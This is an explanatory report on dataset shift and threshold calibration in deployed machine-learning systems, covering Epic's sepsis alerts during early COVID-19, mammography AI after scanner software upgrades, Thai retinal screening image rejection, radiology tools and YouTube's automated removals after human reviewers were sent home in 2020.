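The experiment is evidence that a formula built on those features can perform worse over time. Epic's own weights came from other patients and might have declined more or less. Dutta and colleagues saw no week-to-week decline in version 2, but they followed it for less than six months, which is too short to reveal a slow change. By the end of the decade, the reconstruction's scores hardly separated patients with sepsis from the rest, so a new threshold could not have fixed it.

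## Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, American hospitals cancelled planned operations to prepare for COVID-19, and within weeks their patients were on average much sicker. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model kept scoring patients with the same weights.

### Alerts at 24 hospitals

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* covers four health systems: the University of Michigan, NYU Langone in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St. Louis. Epic's software calculated the scores during patients' stays, from November 2019 to late April 2020. For every hospital, the researchers counted one alert for each day a patient's score reached 6. These counts can differ from the number of alerts nurses received, since a hospital with a threshold of 5 would have sent more.

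The researchers lined up the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case and averaged the daily figures for each week. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of patients who would have triggered an alert if the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day.

| Week, counted from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share triggering an alert | Share if alerts had stayed at 953 |
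|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 13.9% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 14.4% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% | 14.7% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% | 14.6% |

In the eight weeks before the first case, the share had stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%, so the later rise was far outside normal variation. The study mainly compares the first and fifth rows, which are six weeks apart. Over that period, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Nearly all the change came in the three weeks after the first case.

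For a nurse, the share of patients with alerts probably mattered more than the hospital's total number of alerts. On a ward with 20 patients, the rule would have produced about two alerts a day before the pandemic and four a day three weeks after the first case. A nurse with the same number of patients as before would have seen twice as many alerts, even though the hospital's total rose by less than half.

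### Fewer patients and higher scores

The share rises when healthy patients leave, even if nobody's score changes. If none of the 3,525 patients missing from the later week would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts would have been spread over 6,634 patients, and the share would have been 14.4%. An emptier hospital can therefore explain at most 5.0 of the 11.2 percentage points by which the share rose. The rest of the rise comes from 410 additional alerts a day, which sending patients home could not have caused.

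The true number of new alerts was probably higher than 410, because some patients recovering from planned surgery do trigger alerts. If 3% of the missing patients would have done so on a given day, their absence removed about 106 alerts, and the remaining patients must have triggered 516 new ones. If the missing patients would have triggered alerts as often as everyone else, the number of new alerts rises to 741.

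The weekly figures also show that most of the fall in patient numbers came before most of the rise in alerts. By the second week after the first case, the number of patients had fallen almost as far as it would by the third, but there were only 89 more alerts a day than at the start. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients fell by another 5% and alerts rose by 44%. The share rose at first mainly because the hospitals were emptying, and later because the patients or their care had changed.

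Relatively few very sick patients could have caused the increase in alerts. If COVID-19 patients triggered an alert on 60% of days (an invented figure), then about 900 of them in place of average patients, or about one bed in seven, would have added the 410 alerts. A high alert rate among COVID-19 patients is plausible, since more than a quarter of those admitted in the first wave died or needed intensive care.

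Doctors may also have contributed by ordering antibiotics more freely for COVID-19 patients, since antibiotics count towards version 1's scores. The study does not separate this effect from that of the severity of the illness. It reports that the share generally rose at the larger hospitals but varied at the smaller ones.

### Michigan pauses its alerts

The sepsis alerts were live at the University of Michigan, where nurses were the first to report that the model was sending too many. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

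In 2021 Karandeep Singh headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, which oversees such models. *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, published by the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), quotes him as saying that alerts had reached "levels that felt untenable". The 24-hospital study confirmed that the pause coincided with a rise in alerts, but it appeared in November 2021, more than a year and a half after the hospital had to decide. Epic did not respond to a request for comment on the study, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*.

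Pausing alerts stops the correct ones along with the false ones. Michigan probably lost little, because version 1 had flagged only a fifth of its sepsis cases before clinicians began to act on them. Singh described the score as the percent chance of sepsis within six hours. Even if that were exactly right, 94 of every 100 alerts at a score of 6 would be for patients who did not develop sepsis in that time. Nurses already caring for unusually sick patients had good reason to want fewer alerts.

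### Spurious alerts or sicker patients

Singh co-wrote two publications that explain the Michigan alerts differently. The first is *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, the July 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues. It calls the alerts spurious and attributes them to changes in patients' demographic characteristics. It adds that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that once suggested bacterial infection could now just as well mean COVID-19. The letter gives no data for either claim.

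The second, the 24-hospital study, appeared four months later and is more cautious. It mentions distribution shift as a possible cause, but concludes that cancelled surgery and sicker patients can explain the rise in the share. The researchers did not check how many of the alerts were correct.

The nurses' reports don't establish whether a larger share of the alerts was wrong. The letter uses Michigan as an example of clinicians noticing that a model's predictions disagree with their own judgment, which would be a complaint about accuracy. The other accounts mention only the number of alerts, which a nurse can find too high without knowing whether the share of wrong alerts has risen.

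The demographic explanation looks weak, at least for age. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, Ansari and colleagues) compares general-ward patients at Michigan in 2019 with patients who had COVID-19 in 2020. The median age was 61.0 in the 2019 group and 61.8 in the 2020 group. Age is an input to version 1, but a difference of less than a year can't have doubled the alerts. The proportion of Black patients did rise, from 12.6% to 34.5%.

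An increase in ordinary sepsis can't easily explain the doubling either. In Michigan's test on pre-pandemic patients, a threshold of 6 flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and about 17% of the others, a ratio of roughly two to one. If the same ratio applied to daily alerts at the 24 hospitals, about 9% of patients without sepsis and 17% of those with it triggered an alert on a given day. Even if every patient had sepsis, only about 17% would then have triggered an alert, but the actual share reached 21%. This is a rough check, because the ratio comes from one hospital and from whole stays rather than single days. It suggests either that patients without sepsis were scoring higher than before, which would mean more false alarms, or that the septic patients were much sicker than usual.

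According to Kamran and colleagues, the nine-hospital study by Lyons and colleagues found that version 1 separated septic patients from others about equally well among those with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. This resembles the upward drift on the invented ward, where everyone's score rose and the order of the patients hardly changed. It is some evidence against the idea that COVID-19 ruined the model's ranking, although the ranking at those hospitals was poor to begin with. The data also run to June 2022, so the first weeks of the pandemic are a small part of them.

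A stable AUROC does not show that a score of 6 still meant the same risk. Researchers at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals had already seen this problem in models that predict death. *Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning* (Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the models ranked patients about equally well over the years, but all of them came to overestimate the risk.

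The two explanations may partly describe the same alerts. A COVID-19 patient whose lungs are failing has an infection and organ failure, which roughly meets the Sepsis-3 definition, so researchers could count an alert for this patient as correct. But according to the 24-hospital study, hospitals had built their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so the nurse would have had good reason to call the same alert spurious.

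Sicker patients seem certain to have caused part of the rise, given how ill people with COVID-19 were. It is medically plausible that a change in what fever indicated also contributed, but nobody has published the figures needed to test this. The test would require the PPV of the alerts at Michigan in March and April 2020, with bacterial and viral cases counted separately.

### The alerts return

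According to the letter, Michigan's committee decided to "decommission" the model, but the decision was not permanent. When the 24-hospital study came out in November 2021, Singh said, "We use an alerting threshold of 6 at Michigan Medicine", so the alerts had probably returned by then. In their 2024 paper, Kamran and colleagues also described the threshold of 6 as in use. According to Wong and colleagues, version 1 triggered Michigan's live alerts until version 2 replaced it in November 2024.

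None of these publications gives the date the alerts resumed, explains why the hospital resumed them, or mentions retraining version 1. The threshold was the same before and after the pause. The number of alerts may have fallen by itself once planned operations resumed and healthier patients returned, but the 24-hospital data end in April 2020, when the share was still at its highest.

### Predicting deterioration instead of sepsis

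Epic also offers a more general warning score, the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates a patient's risk of soon dying or needing intensive care or resuscitation and is updated every 15 minutes. Cummings and colleagues tested it on past records from Michigan and found that it ranked COVID-19 patients by risk at least as well as it ranked other patients. The AUROC was 0.763 for patients without COVID-19 in 2019 and 0.803 for 607 COVID-19 cases from March to September 2020. Singh and colleagues had earlier found an AUROC of 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.84) in 174 COVID-19 patients.

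Cummings and colleagues had built a competing model, PICTURE, from Michigan records of 2014 to 2018. They largely left out medications and other treatments, because treatment varies by disease and a model that relies on it may not work for a new disease. PICTURE's training data included no COVID-19 patients, and its AUROC was also higher for COVID-19 patients (0.849) than for other patients (0.819).

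One reason may be that COVID-19 did not change the warning signs of what these models predict. The inputs that most affected PICTURE's scores for COVID-19 patients were fast breathing, heavy oxygen support, low blood oxygen and impaired consciousness. A patient with those signs is in danger whatever the cause. A sepsis model has the harder task of telling one cause from others that produce similar readings.

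Even a score that ranked patients well would have produced more alerts per patient during COVID-19. Only 4.0% of the 2019 patients died or had another of the adverse events that the study counted, compared with 24.3% of the COVID-19 patients. A hypothetical threshold with a sensitivity of 0.45 and a false positive rate of 0.10, which fits an AUROC of about 0.8, would flag 11% of the 2019 patients with a PPV of 16%, and 19% of the COVID-19 patients with a PPV of 59%. Alerts per patient would rise by more than half, and a much larger share would be correct. If sicker patients fully explained the rise in alerts, we would expect this pattern, and a hospital would need more staff to answer the alerts rather than a pause in them.

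The two groups are not exactly comparable. For COVID-19 patients, the researchers had no data on cardiac arrests, and they counted intensive care given outside the usual units. They also judged every score separately rather than each stay once, which can greatly change the results. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) found acceptable discrimination when more than 5 million scores were judged separately, but poor discrimination when the 13,737 patients' results were judged by stay. At Tufts, by contrast, the sepsis model had looked better by stay than by hour.

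### Would retraining have helped?

Rahmani and colleagues, who worked for the company Dascena, ran simulations to compare keeping a sepsis model unchanged with retraining it. They used 112,972 patient encounters from four hospitals between January 2018 and January 2022. Their main model used boosted trees, as Epic's version 2 does, to predict sepsis 24 hours ahead from age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results.

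In a scenario representing a major event such as the pandemic, the unchanged model ended with an AUROC of 0.811 and the retrained one with 0.868. In a scenario with an ordinary change in the inputs, the figures were 0.853 and 0.874. The gap between the two models was almost three times as large after the major event. Retraining gave mixed results with a second type of model, a recurrent neural network.

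The simulation suggests that a sepsis model can lose some of its ability to rank patients in a pandemic, whereas Lyons and colleagues found little difference between patients with and without COVID-19. The results are compatible because the simulation compares an old model with a better replacement, while Lyons and colleagues compared two groups of patients under the same model. Rahmani and colleagues also mention Duckworth's study of emergency-department patients, in which the relative importance of a model's inputs changed after the pandemic began.

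In one simulation, Rahmani and colleagues changed the definition of sepsis partway through and retrained the boosted trees on a mixture of old and new labels. For most of the period, the retrained model did worse than the one they had not retrained. It did better only when they relabeled all the old cases under the new definition. Michigan would have faced a similar difficulty in April 2020, because before retraining it would have had to decide whether severe COVID-19 without a bacterial infection counted as sepsis.

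## Medical imaging when the scanner, the software or the clinic changed

Medical imaging scores can change even when the patients stay much the same, unlike the sepsis scores in the spring of 2020, which changed along with the patients. The imaging model's only input is a picture, which a new machine, a software update or a badly lit room can alter. A breast screening service in northeast Scotland provides an unusually clear example.

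### A preset threshold in Aberdeen

Britain invites women aged about 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two people read each set of images, a third settles disagreements, and the service calls some women back for more tests. The share it calls back is the recall rate. (Machine-learning researchers also use "recall" to mean sensitivity, which is a different quantity.)

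Researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, a commercial system from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 past breast screens from April 2016 to March 2019. Mia gives each woman a score between 0 and 1 based on the four standard images, and Kheiron's preset threshold for recall was 0.1117. Because the screens were past cases, the scores did not affect anyone's care.

At that threshold Mia would have recalled 26,671 women, or 47.7%, whereas the human readers had recalled 5.0%. Yet the model ranked the women very well, with an AUROC of 0.95, and it would have caught 438 of the 450 cancers the readers had found.

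All five of the service's machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from Hologic and three other manufacturers, but had not evaluated it on this model. Mia's earlier calibration had included an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia.

A low threshold can also cause a very high recall rate, so a high rate alone does not prove that the images were unfamiliar. *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) describes a retrospective test of another tool, Transpara, on 26,693 digital mammograms. Transpara's recall rate was 14% at one cutoff and 41.8% at a lower one, compared with 7.2% for the radiologists. In Aberdeen, the evidence that the equipment mattered came only after Kheiron had adjusted the threshold.

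### A jump on a different date at each machine

Kheiron received 16,204 screens from the service and used them to set a site threshold of 0.2938. The researchers plotted the monthly recall rate at this threshold for each machine. The rate jumped at four of the five machines, each time on a different date. The researchers found the explanation in the image headers, the technical data that accompany every picture. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's own software from version 1.7 to version 1.8.

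| Monthly recall rate | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia at 0.2938 | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The staggered dates make this explanation convincing, because a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. Kheiron also did not update Mia during the study. The upgrade contained several enhancements that may affect the images, and it is still unclear which raised the scores.

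The human readers had no difficulty with the new images. The first reader's sensitivity was 85.4% before the upgrade and 87.9% after it, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared hardly changed. Staff therefore had no reason to suspect the images. If Mia had been making live decisions, the first sign of trouble would probably have been more patients than usual at the clinic.

A single recall rate for the whole service would have hidden the jump, because only 18% of the screens came from upgraded machines. The midpoints of the ranges in the table are about 11% for machines with the old software and 31% for upgraded ones, which gives an overall rate of between 14% and 15%. That looks like the result of one slightly low threshold. Once every machine had the new software, the overall rate would have been about 31%.

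Kheiron therefore set two thresholds, 0.2712 for machines running version 1.7 and 0.4319 for those running version 1.8. The service would recall a woman with a score of 0.35 if her machine ran version 1.7, but not if it ran version 1.8. Because the upgraded machines had imaged so few cancers, Kheiron needed 35 extra cases to make the second threshold less subject to chance.

### The price of fewer recalls

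The researchers checked the new thresholds on the 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to set them. Those screens included 303 cancers that routine screening had found.

| | Women recalled | Recall rate | Cancers flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 21,929 | 48.3% | 298 | 1.4% |
| Mia, two new thresholds | 5,896 | 13.0% | 277 | 4.7% |
| First human reader | 2,446 | 5.4% | 261 | 10.7% |

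The new thresholds avoided 16,033 recalls but flagged 21 fewer cancers, or about 760 recalls avoided for each cancer no longer flagged. The old threshold was not a realistic alternative, because no screening service could recall half the women it screens. But the new recall rate of 13.0% is still above the British standard, which requires a rate below 9% after double reading and arbitration. Mia flagged 16 more cancers than the first reader, with 3,450 more recalls, or about 216 for each additional cancer.

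These figures somewhat favour the human readers, because the 303 cancers are by definition ones that the readers caught between them. Another 138 women in the test set had interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Mia would have recalled 47 of them. Some of those 47 cancers might not have been visible even to a reader who looked again, so a recall would not necessarily have led to an earlier diagnosis.

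With the two thresholds, recall rates still differed between machines, ranging from 11.9% to 15.5%. The difference was statistically significant, but the highest rate came from the mobile unit, which contributed only 839 screens.

### The same service goes live

The Aberdeen service used a newer version of Mia on live cases between February and October 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 10,889 women. Because of the earlier findings, the service paused all changes to the machines' hardware and software during the study.

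Kheiron had recommended recalibrating Mia before the start, but the team lacked the time and approvals to do so. The team used thresholds based on the old images, although the machines were by then running software version 1.10. Mia flagged 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the retrospective test.

de Vries and colleagues suggest natural variation or the newer machine software as possible reasons. With samples this large, chance would rarely move the rate by more than about 0.7 percentage points, so something had probably changed. It could have been the women, the machines or Mia itself. The increase was small compared with the tripling after the earlier upgrade, and the old thresholds were still usable.

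The live system's design also limited the harm a bad threshold could do. Two people read every mammogram without seeing Mia's result. If they decided against a recall but Mia flagged the mammogram, two or three senior readers looked at it again. They reviewed 1,345 cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 additional cancers. Almost two thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less.

If another upgrade had tripled the number of extra reviews, the senior readers would have had about 4,000 cases to look at but could have dismissed most of them quickly. A fall in the scores would have been harder to notice. The readers would have had fewer cases to review, and some of the 11 cancers would have been found later.

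An old coding error caused more disruption than the threshold did. It ended sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those otherwise eligible, never reached Mia. The usual two human readers still assessed those images, so the women missed only the extra check.

### Silent tests in London

Google's researchers met a similar problem when they ran their own mammography model at 12 screening sites in London, without letting it influence care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that they set the model's threshold using images from 2016 but ran the London test in 2023.

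After about two weeks, the model was recalling 11.3% of women at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold, and the model's recall rates over the following weeks were 6.7% and 10%. The rate at the second service was still about twice the first reader's. The AUROC was 0.98 both in the old data and in the London test, so the researchers could not have detected the wrong threshold from it.

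The researchers acted on recall rates because these are available immediately. Changes in sensitivity take longer to detect because cancers are rare, with only 73 among the 9,266 women in the whole test. Kelly and colleagues also saw large weekly swings in the mix of women attending, which affected the human readers as well as the model. Some of the apparent improvement after the reset may therefore have come from a change in that mix.

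In the retrospective part of the study, the model recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. The Aberdeen case involved the same two types of machine but a different company's AI. If the London sites replaced older machines between 2016 and 2023, that could explain part of the jump. The comparison is not conclusive, though, because the two machines were used on different women.

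Testing a system locally before use can prevent poor performance when it is introduced. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a retrospective study at two English screening centers, the developer first used 10,000 cases from each center to choose a threshold that gave a suitable recall rate. The developer said it would do the same before any deployment in the national program.

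But a software upgrade can make those 10,000 cases obsolete. At Aberdeen's 2023 screening attendance, the service would need about four months to collect another 10,000. A provisional threshold based on the first two weeks, as in London, would be less precise but available much sooner.

### One cutoff for several makes of machine

A screening program may use machines from different manufacturers at once. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested this on 22,673 past mammograms from six sites in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. A commercial tool from iCAD gave each case a score up to 100. They chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy women not flagged), first for all machines together and then for each manufacturer separately.

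| Machine | Flagged at 23 | Sensitivity at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Sensitivity at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

With the shared threshold of 23, the tool missed a third of the cancers on Philips images. Human readers had caught 94% of the cancers on the same images, so most of them were visible. Anyone counting only false alarms would still have rated the Philips machine the best of the three, because about 8% of its flagged cases were cancers, compared with about 2.4% on the Siemens machine (both calculated from the published rates).

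Separate thresholds cut the total number of flagged cases by almost a third and missed slightly fewer cancers, but they did not solve the problem with Philips images. The median score for cancers found by screening was 28 on Philips images, 75 on Siemens and 74 on GE, so many cancers on Philips images scored no higher than healthy breasts. An iCAD executive said the company had trained the tool mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues conclude that a screening program may have to stop using an AI tool on certain machines.

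The Philips group had only 35 cancers, so the true sensitivity at its own threshold could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which tends to make the thresholds look slightly better than they would on new mammograms.

Swedish results suggest that Philips images do not always need a lower threshold. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI tools on past images from GE and Philips machines. For each tool, they found the threshold that matched the radiologists' cancer detection rate on one make of machine, then applied it to the other.

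Using the GE threshold on Philips images raised the false positive rate by 63% for one tool and by about 440%, to more than five times the original rate, for the other two. Using the Philips threshold on GE images reduced false positives by 39% to 78%, but the tools also detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers. All three therefore needed a higher threshold on Philips images than on GE images, whereas the Swiss tool needed a lower one, so a hospital can't apply one AI product's correction to another, even for the same make of machine.

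Matching the manufacturer is not enough either. Schurz and colleagues found significant differences in performance between two Swedish regions that both used GE machines, and suspect that different machine models and software versions were responsible. They also found that a threshold set only on women in their forties produced between 130% and 232% more false alarms in the full screening population, aged 40 to 74.

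Comparing machines from different manufacturers can mislead when the clinics serve different populations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* describes a study of 200,000 Norwegian examinations, half from Siemens machines and half from Hologic. The AI software put 3.3% of the Siemens examinations in the highest category of breast density and 6.7% of the Hologic ones. But the women examined on Hologic machines were more likely to live in cities, so the machines may not explain the whole difference. The Aberdeen evidence is stronger because it compares the same machines before and after an upgrade.

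Despite these problems, AI has performed well in live screening. In a large Swedish randomized trial, AI-supported screening found more clinically relevant cancers without a higher rate of false positives, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). An earlier analysis of the trial, covering about 80,000 women, found that AI also cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial is good evidence for the tool under the conditions in the Swedish clinics, but it does not guarantee the same results after the equipment changes.

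### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

Google's system for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness, had a different kind of threshold. Nurses in Thailand photograph patients' eyes during check-ups. Previously, they sent the photos to a specialist elsewhere, and a result could take up to ten weeks. Google's model could in principle give one in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%.

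The model was trained on high-quality images, and its designers made it reject any image below a set quality standard. This protects patients against confident errors on unfamiliar input. But *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), based on observations of and interviews with nurses at eleven Thai clinics using the system, found that the standard did not suit the conditions there.

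MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing a photograph. They were especially frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image and thought the extra appointment unnecessary.

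Slow internet connections made the delays worse because the system had to upload each image for processing. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

The share of patients affected may have been higher than the share of images rejected. Suppose the system needs one good image of each eye and rejects 20% of images. If the rejections are independent, 36% of patients will have at least one rejected image. If both eyes always pass or fail together, 20% will. The real figure was probably somewhere in between, since the same dim room affects both images.

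Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and the health ministry wanted to screen 60% of those people each year. If the ministry had used this system for that 60%, and a fifth of them had needed a specialist because the system rejected their image, each specialist would have had about 2,700 more patients a year. Under the old arrangement, a specialist could have tried to read a poor photograph before asking the patient to travel.

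Google's researchers responded by working with local staff on new procedures. One idea was to train nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases, and another was to adapt the model to imperfect images. Either could reduce unnecessary trips, but accepting lower-quality images could also lead the model to make more mistakes.

The model's disease assessments remained accurate in live use. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening program between December 2018 and March 2020. The model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and specialists checked every image as a precaution. The program referred 31.5% of the patients, but this figure combines referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and unusable images, so it does not show how many patients were referred only because of an unusable image.

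### Chest X-rays and CT scans at different hospitals

In 2018, before any of these deployments, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and found that they often did worse on images from other hospitals. The networks could also identify the hospital an X-ray came from almost perfectly. Because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, a network could improve its score by recognizing the hospital rather than the disease, which would not help it detect pneumonia elsewhere.

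More recent tools are much better, but the amount of work they save still depends on the patients. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review, covers tools that can handle an X-ray without a radiologist. Their average sensitivity was 97.8%, but the share of X-rays they could handle alone ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. Most of the variation came from whether a study looked at an ordinary population or one with an unusually high risk of disease.

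In the largest recent study, the tool could settle 54.8% of more than half a million X-rays. At that rate, a clinic with 1,000 X-rays a month would have 452 left for its radiologists. If its patients were so ill that the tool could settle only 15%, the radiologists would have 850 to read. A clinic that had staffed for 452 would then need almost twice the radiologist hours it had planned, even if the tool was working correctly.

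Tests of one commercial tool illustrate a different risk: false alarms can stay rare while the share of missed cases varies. The tool looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on CT scans ordered for other reasons. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025) compares results from several hospitals. In three earlier studies, between 99.6% and 99.8% of patients without a clot got no alert, but the share of patients with a clot who did get one (the tool's sensitivity) was 82.5%, 90.7% and 95.5%.

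False alarms created almost the same workload in all three groups, at two to four per 1,000 scans. The number of missed clots, calculated from the sensitivity and prevalence in each study, ranged from about one to almost four per 1,000. A department that monitored only false alarms would not see this difference. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the study with the lowest sensitivity included only about 40 patients with clots. However, the false alarm rate in the 2025 evaluation's own data was significantly higher than the 0.4% in one of the earlier studies.

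*Artificial Intelligence in Acute Neuroimaging Pathways* (2025) notes that more tools for brain hemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull, have now been tested at several sites. It still finds large differences between studies and lists thresholds, case mix, scanner manufacturers and image reconstruction software among the causes. In one study described in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a tool performed best on emergency and hospital patients and worst on outpatients. Extending such a tool from a hospital's emergency department to its outpatient clinic would change the case mix even if the scanner stayed the same.

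The same review covers a hospital that compared patients before and after it adopted a hemorrhage tool from Aidoc. The average stay of patients with a hemorrhage fell from 10.9 to 9.6 days. The tool may have helped by moving urgent scans to the front of the queue, but other improvements at the hospital in that period could also have shortened the stays.

*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a clinic in Singapore that has used AI to sort live chest X-rays since January 2025, after validating the tool locally. If the tool classifies an X-ray as abnormal, a radiologist reports on it the same day. If the tool classifies it as normal, the patient's doctor can act on that result at once, but a radiologist still reports on the X-ray by the following day. The clinic therefore gets a label for every case, including those the tool passed, and can discover a missed abnormality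 within about a day. However, radiologists have just as many X-rays to read as before.

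## Automatic removal when human moderators were sent home in 2020

The Singapore clinic can check its AI because radiologists still read every X-ray. Online platforms lost much of their equivalent check in March 2020, when YouTube and Facebook sent human reviewers home to protect them from COVID-19. The classifiers kept scoring videos and posts, but the platforms suddenly had too few people to look at the cases in the review band. People may have posted different things during the pandemic, but the shortage of reviewers would have caused problems even if they hadn't.

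Both companies expected this difficulty. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told reporters that the company might be "a little less effective in the near term" (Michigan Public, 2020). Google, which owns YouTube, warned in *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* that automated systems were not always as accurate as people, and that YouTube might remove some videos that broke no rules.

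### From flag to removal

Google had deliberately configured these systems to flag videos that might break the rules, which was sensible as long as a person made the final decision. A flag meant only that a reviewer should check the video before deciding whether to delete it. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers normally clear millions of flagged videos every quarter.

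Suppose the software flags 1,000 videos and 400 of them break the rules. Reviewers would remove those 400 and clear the other 600. Without reviewers, the platform can delete all 1,000, leave all 1,000 up, or choose a new cutoff within the flagged range of scores, which might catch 300 of the 400 but also delete 150 videos that don't break the rules. No cutoff can do as well as the reviewers, because the scores don't cleanly separate the videos that break the rules from those that don't.

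YouTube described a similar choice. It could limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let the software remove more videos without review, knowing that some of them would not break its rules. It chose to remove more, and went furthest on violent extremism and child safety, where it said it had accepted lower accuracy. Meta also chose wider removal when it lowered its thresholds in October 2023.

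Normally, when YouTube removes a video, the channel that posted it can receive a strike. YouTube bars a channel from posting for a week after one strike and for two weeks after a second, and closes it after three within 90 days. In March 2020, YouTube announced that it would not issue strikes for videos removed without human review unless it had high confidence that they broke the rules. It also became more cautious about which videos it promoted.

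The strike rule effectively added another threshold. YouTube did not publish the actual values, so the numbers here are invented. If the software removed videos at a score of 0.7 and issued strikes only at 0.95, a video scored at 0.8 would be removed but its owner could keep posting. This is a reasonable way to handle a score that has become less reliable for its purpose, since an owner can recover more easily from losing one video than from losing a channel.

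The rule may have worked. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) reports that YouTube removed roughly 2 million channels in each of the first two quarters, even though video removals doubled. This is only weak evidence, because the totals don't show why YouTube closed each channel.

### YouTube's figures

The second quarter of 2020 was the first full quarter under the new arrangement. Most of the figures below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the first-quarter reinstatement figures come from Tubefilter. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

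| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Tubefilter reports 6.1 million first-quarter removals, but only the lower figure is consistent with YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled. Removals for violent extremism rose the most, from about 260,000 to 921,000.

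The additional removals were probably less accurate than the overall success rate indicates. Appeals rose by 159,000 from the first quarter, and reinstatements rose by 120,000. If the kinds of video that YouTube was already removing produced as many appeals and reinstatements as before, about 75% of the appeals against the additional removals succeeded, three times the old rate. We would expect this if YouTube had started removing videos from the review band.

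### What an appeal can measure

When an owner appeals a removal, a person reviews the video and decides whether the removal was right, which gives the platform a label. In the second quarter of 2020, the owners of more than 97% of removed videos did not appeal, so the platform got no such label for those videos.

The 161,000 reinstatements therefore give a minimum. At least 1.4% of the removals were wrong, assuming that YouTube was right to reinstate those videos. To get from the minimum to an estimate, we would need to know h, the share of wrongly removed videos whose owners appealed and won:

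wrongful removals = reinstatements / h

YouTube wrongly removed about 480,000 videos (4% of the total) if h was one in three, or 1.6 million (14%) if it was one in ten. We can't tell from the appeal figures which estimate is closer.

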